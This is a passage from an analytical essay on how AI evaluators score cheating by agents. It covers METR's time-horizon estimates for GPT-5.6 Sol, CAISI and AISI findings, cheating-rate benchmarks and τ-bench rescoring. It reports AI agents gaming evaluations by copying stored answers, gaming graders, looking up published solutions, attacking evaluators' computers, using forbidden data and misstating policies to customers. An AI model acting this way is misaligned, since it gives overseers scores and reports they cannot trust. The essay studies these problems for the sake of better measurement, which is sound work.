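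METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It distrusts its task suite for estimates above 16 hours, and the largest figure is far above that. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end. The figure of 11.3 hours is within the suite's range, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and it depends both on METR having caught the cheating and on its decision to count cheating as failure.

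METR still drew a conclusion about the model from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that it could fully automate AI research, or that it had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

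### What each rule assumes about the task

Counting cheating as failure makes the constraints part of the task, as when Nagel's man wants a car without borrowing from his friends. The resulting score measures how much work the agent does within the rules, which is what an employer would usually want to know. It is a less direct measure of what the agent is able to do within the rules, because an agent that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets a failure, as did the agent that refused to touch the accounting code.

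Counting cheating as success assumes that only the end state matters. This seems to suit a hazard assessor, who wants to know what an agent could achieve by any means, but some of those means exist only in the test. For example, an agent can copy a stored answer only because the evaluator stored one. NIST makes a similar point about coding benchmarks built from old bugs, since a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up how somebody else later fixed it.

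This rule also changes what a time horizon measures, because copying an answer may be no harder on a task that takes a person thirty hours than on one that takes an hour. A long horizon would then show that the agent is good at finding leaked answers. The hazard assessor may well worry about that ability, but it differs from the ability to carry out a thirty-hour project.

An evaluator who discards the cheating runs measures the agent's performance only on the runs that remain. To treat that result as the agent's ability, the evaluator has to assume that those runs are a fair sample of how the agent would have done without cheating.

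### Why discarding runs is not a neutral compromise

Whether it is fair to discard cheating runs depends on when the agent cheats. Discarding a run looks neutral because the run counts neither for the agent nor against it, and METR's figure of 71 hours falls between the other two.

Imagine an agent that can honestly complete 90% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives it a time horizon of about 5.5 hours. The agent never cheats on the short tasks, but it cheats successfully in 60 out of 100 attempts at the long ones. Suppose first that it cheats only when it is stuck, and then that it decides at random whether to cheat before it starts:

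| 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks | Cheats only when stuck | Decides at random beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 20 | 8 |
| Honest failures | 20 | 32 |
| Cheating runs | 60 | 60 |
| Success rate (and time horizon) if cheating is failure | 20% (5.5 hours) | 8% (3.7 hours) |
| If the evaluator discards cheating runs | 50% (16 hours) | 20% (5.5 hours) |
| If cheating is success | 80% (about 1,800 hours) | 68% (68 hours) |

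The agent's honest ability is the same in both columns. If it cheats only when stuck, every cheating run replaces an honest failure. Counting those runs as failures then measures its ability correctly, while discarding them removes three-quarters of the failures and nearly triples the estimated time horizon. If it decides at random before starting whether to cheat, its 40 honest attempts are a fair sample. Discarding the cheating runs is then correct, and counting them as failures understates the agent's ability.

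An evaluator who sees only the totals can't distinguish these two agents. Transcripts may show whether an agent tried an honest method first, and there is some reason to expect agents to cheat when honest methods fail. NIST mentions an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. Agents get stuck more often on long tasks, so if they cheat when stuck, discarding the runs in which they cheated would inflate their scores most on the tasks that determine a long time horizon.

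The example also suggests how a figure like 270 hours can arise. When cheating counts as success, the first agent's success rate falls only from 90% to 80% as task length increases from one hour to 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which it would reach 50%, an evaluator has to extend a nearly flat curve far beyond the longest task.

Evaluators who discard cheating runs must still rule on what counts as cheating to decide which runs to discard. NIST suggests that evaluators may discard these runs when they are rare, but that they might build a check into the scoring and mark them as failures when cheating affects many tasks. This advice is sensible because discarding a run or failing it makes little difference to the result if only one run in a hundred is in doubt. Closing the loophole and repeating the task is better still, since it supplies the missing data unless the agent finds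 another loophole.

### Whether cheating is just a broken instruction

If cheating only meant breaking an instruction, nobody would need values to detect it. A reviewer could simply compare the transcript with the rules.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into "solution contamination", where the agent finds information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. This definition covers many cases, but CAISI's search of its old transcripts shows that evaluators use the word "cheating" more broadly.

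CAISI ran Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past competitions, without telling agents not to look up published solutions on the internet. When agents did so, CAISI counted it as cheating even though it broke no stated rule. On another security benchmark, CVE-Bench, CAISI's rule was too broad. It forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, which, read literally, ruled out downloading the software's source code. But CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to do this, as human researchers often do. CAISI therefore could not identify cheating just by checking whether an agent had broken a stated rule.

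CAISI has since rewritten both sets of instructions. The new CVE-Bench rules allow agents to inspect the source code, and an agent fails if it causes the required effect without using the specified flaw. A reviewer can now apply these rules mostly by comparing the transcript with them. But to write them, CAISI first had to decide which methods the test should permit.

METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often models cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours may therefore not be a fixed property of the model. If a clearer instruction had led it to try honest methods more often, the same scoring rule might have given a different time horizon. NIST similarly warns that a benchmark with ambiguous rules may measure how models treat those rules as well as the ability it was meant to test.

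### What the task-writer was entitled to expect

The opposite view is that calling something cheating always assumes that the task-writer was entitled to expect better. Some of the wording evaluators use supports this. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an action as cheating only if it is out of scope or against the rules, and achieves a goal through a solution the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". The words "should not" go beyond reporting what was intended and make a judgement about what the task ought to permit.

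In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, it is hard to identify cheating from the action alone, because agents are supposed to break into simulated systems. Breaking in becomes cheating when the target is outside the task, such as the evaluator's own computers. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, which AISI thinks may be due to genuine misunderstanding.

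An evaluator can rule a score invalid despite such misunderstandings, without having to show that the model should have known better. If an examiner leaves the answers on a desk and a candidate copies them, people may disagree about whether the examiner had a right to complain but still agree that the mark is no evidence that the candidate knows the subject. AISI's use of the word "cheating" likewise does not necessarily imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

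*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) builds this difference into its labels. A reviewer may call a pass "unearned" without calling it a violation, which requires further evidence. In some categories, the agent's attempt must have affected the scoring, and in others there must be direct evidence that the agent noticed a failure or mismatch and still used the result. An evaluator can therefore refuse to count a pass without accusing the agent of anything, which is close to Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising.

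Whether a solution counts as cheating usually depends on what the task-writer meant to test, even when it seems to depend on what the agent was entitled to do. Cybench is meant to test skill at solving security puzzles, and whether copying a published solution demonstrates that skill is a factual question. People can agree on the answer even if they disagree about whether CAISI was careless to leave the internet open.

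A task's purpose doesn't always determine which means an evaluator should forbid. CAISI found that agents also used the internet to install software, read documentation and consult a public database of factorised numbers, which it considered legitimate. It weighed the risk of cheating against the risk of underestimating what agents could do under realistic conditions, and decided to run its coding evaluations entirely offline but let agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved sites. Another evaluator could weigh those risks differently and get different scores without misunderstanding any of the tasks.

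### Forbidden data that may have helped

In the invoice example, deleting the checks left the customer with wrong dates, but some forbidden methods improve the work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 312 runs in which coding agents produced prediction programs, which the researchers scored on data that no agent had read. Agents broke the rules in ten runs. In five, the agent added a labelled evaluation file to its training data, and in the other five it computed some of its inputs from the whole batch of cases it had to score.

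The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs. Removing those runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. But the runs that used the extra file may have scored well because more data improved their programs, not because the programs fooled the scorer.

Whether those runs succeeded depends on why the rule existed. A customer who is free to use the extra data might be delighted with the program, but one who has no right to the data would have to discard it. A researcher comparing agents has a reason to exclude the runs in either case, since the other agents worked with less data. The study's central comparisons did not depend on whether the researchers excluded the ten runs, so readers can accept those comparisons even if they disagree about the rule.

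### Correct bookings and broken procedures

The makers of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, admit that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's or airline's policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, rescored attempts by three models to find out how often this happened.

The revised score is the original score, 1 or 0, multiplied by the results of six further checks, each also 1 or 0. A run that originally counted as a success therefore becomes a failure if it fails any check. Four procedural checks test whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, and reported prices and other data accurately. The other two test whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

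| Model | Retail, original | Retail, rescored | Airline, original | Airline, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one check. Mistral-Large-3 had been ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks but fell behind after the rescoring.

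GPT-5 did most of this checking, including on its own attempts. Cao and colleagues then reviewed all 131 successes that GPT-5 had disqualified on the airline tasks, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the disqualifications for each model. This is good evidence that the breaches were real, but it can't reveal any that GPT-5 missed.

Many of the airline violations were not forbidden means in the ordinary sense. Depending on the model, only 24% to 35% were actions against the policy, while 26% to 48% were misstatements of it. If an agent changes a booking correctly but tells the customer the wrong refund rule, the wrong information is arguably a fault in the result, which the database check was too narrow to detect.

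The number of breaches also depends on which rules an evaluator includes. Studies of τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, give very different pictures:

- *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them (83%). Its checks included a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which needn't affect the outcome.
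- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checked 1,368 retail attempts for breaches of two rules that the benchmark doesn't score. One concerned looking up products before confirming the customer's identity, and the other concerned changing an address after changing the items in an order. At most 28 attempts (2%) broke either rule.
- *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy, even though the final database was correct.

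These studies used different models and counted different things, so the choice of rules doesn't explain the whole range. But whether a badly timed message counts matters a good deal.

Once a rule is written, whether an agent broke it is a matter of fact, but the evaluator must still decide whether the breach cancels a success, and the policy may not specify which breaches are serious enough. Cao and colleagues treat all breaches as equally disqualifying and suggest weighting them by risk in future. An airline might consider an unauthorised refund disastrous and a badly timed message trivial. An evaluator who assigns those weights without consulting the airline is relying on their own view of what matters.

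### How common such disputes are

METR's report is about one model that cheated unusually often, so it can't show how often the choice of scoring rule changes a result this much. Hamin and Edelman found that successful cheating was far rarer in CAISI's old logs. It accounted for 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs in each category on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, and the logs came from different sets of models. NIST adds that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model in the Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a hidden answer, and none guessed correctly.

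AISI found that all five models it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so its rates are lower bounds. They count attempts, which do not affect a score if they fail or a reviewer catches them.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% to 78% on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark designed to measure cheating. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the center, told the outlet that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour. The security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in its own test, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on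 Gray Swan's test, so a single model's rate depends on the situations the testers choose.

None of these figures shows how often reviewers disagree about a verdict, since the number of cheating attempts doesn't determine how many are disputed. To measure disagreement, researchers would have to take a random sample of runs from many evaluations, including runs no monitor had flagged, and have several reviewers rule on each one independently. They could then count how often the reviewers disagreed, and how often the disagreement changed a model's score enough to matter to somebody using it.
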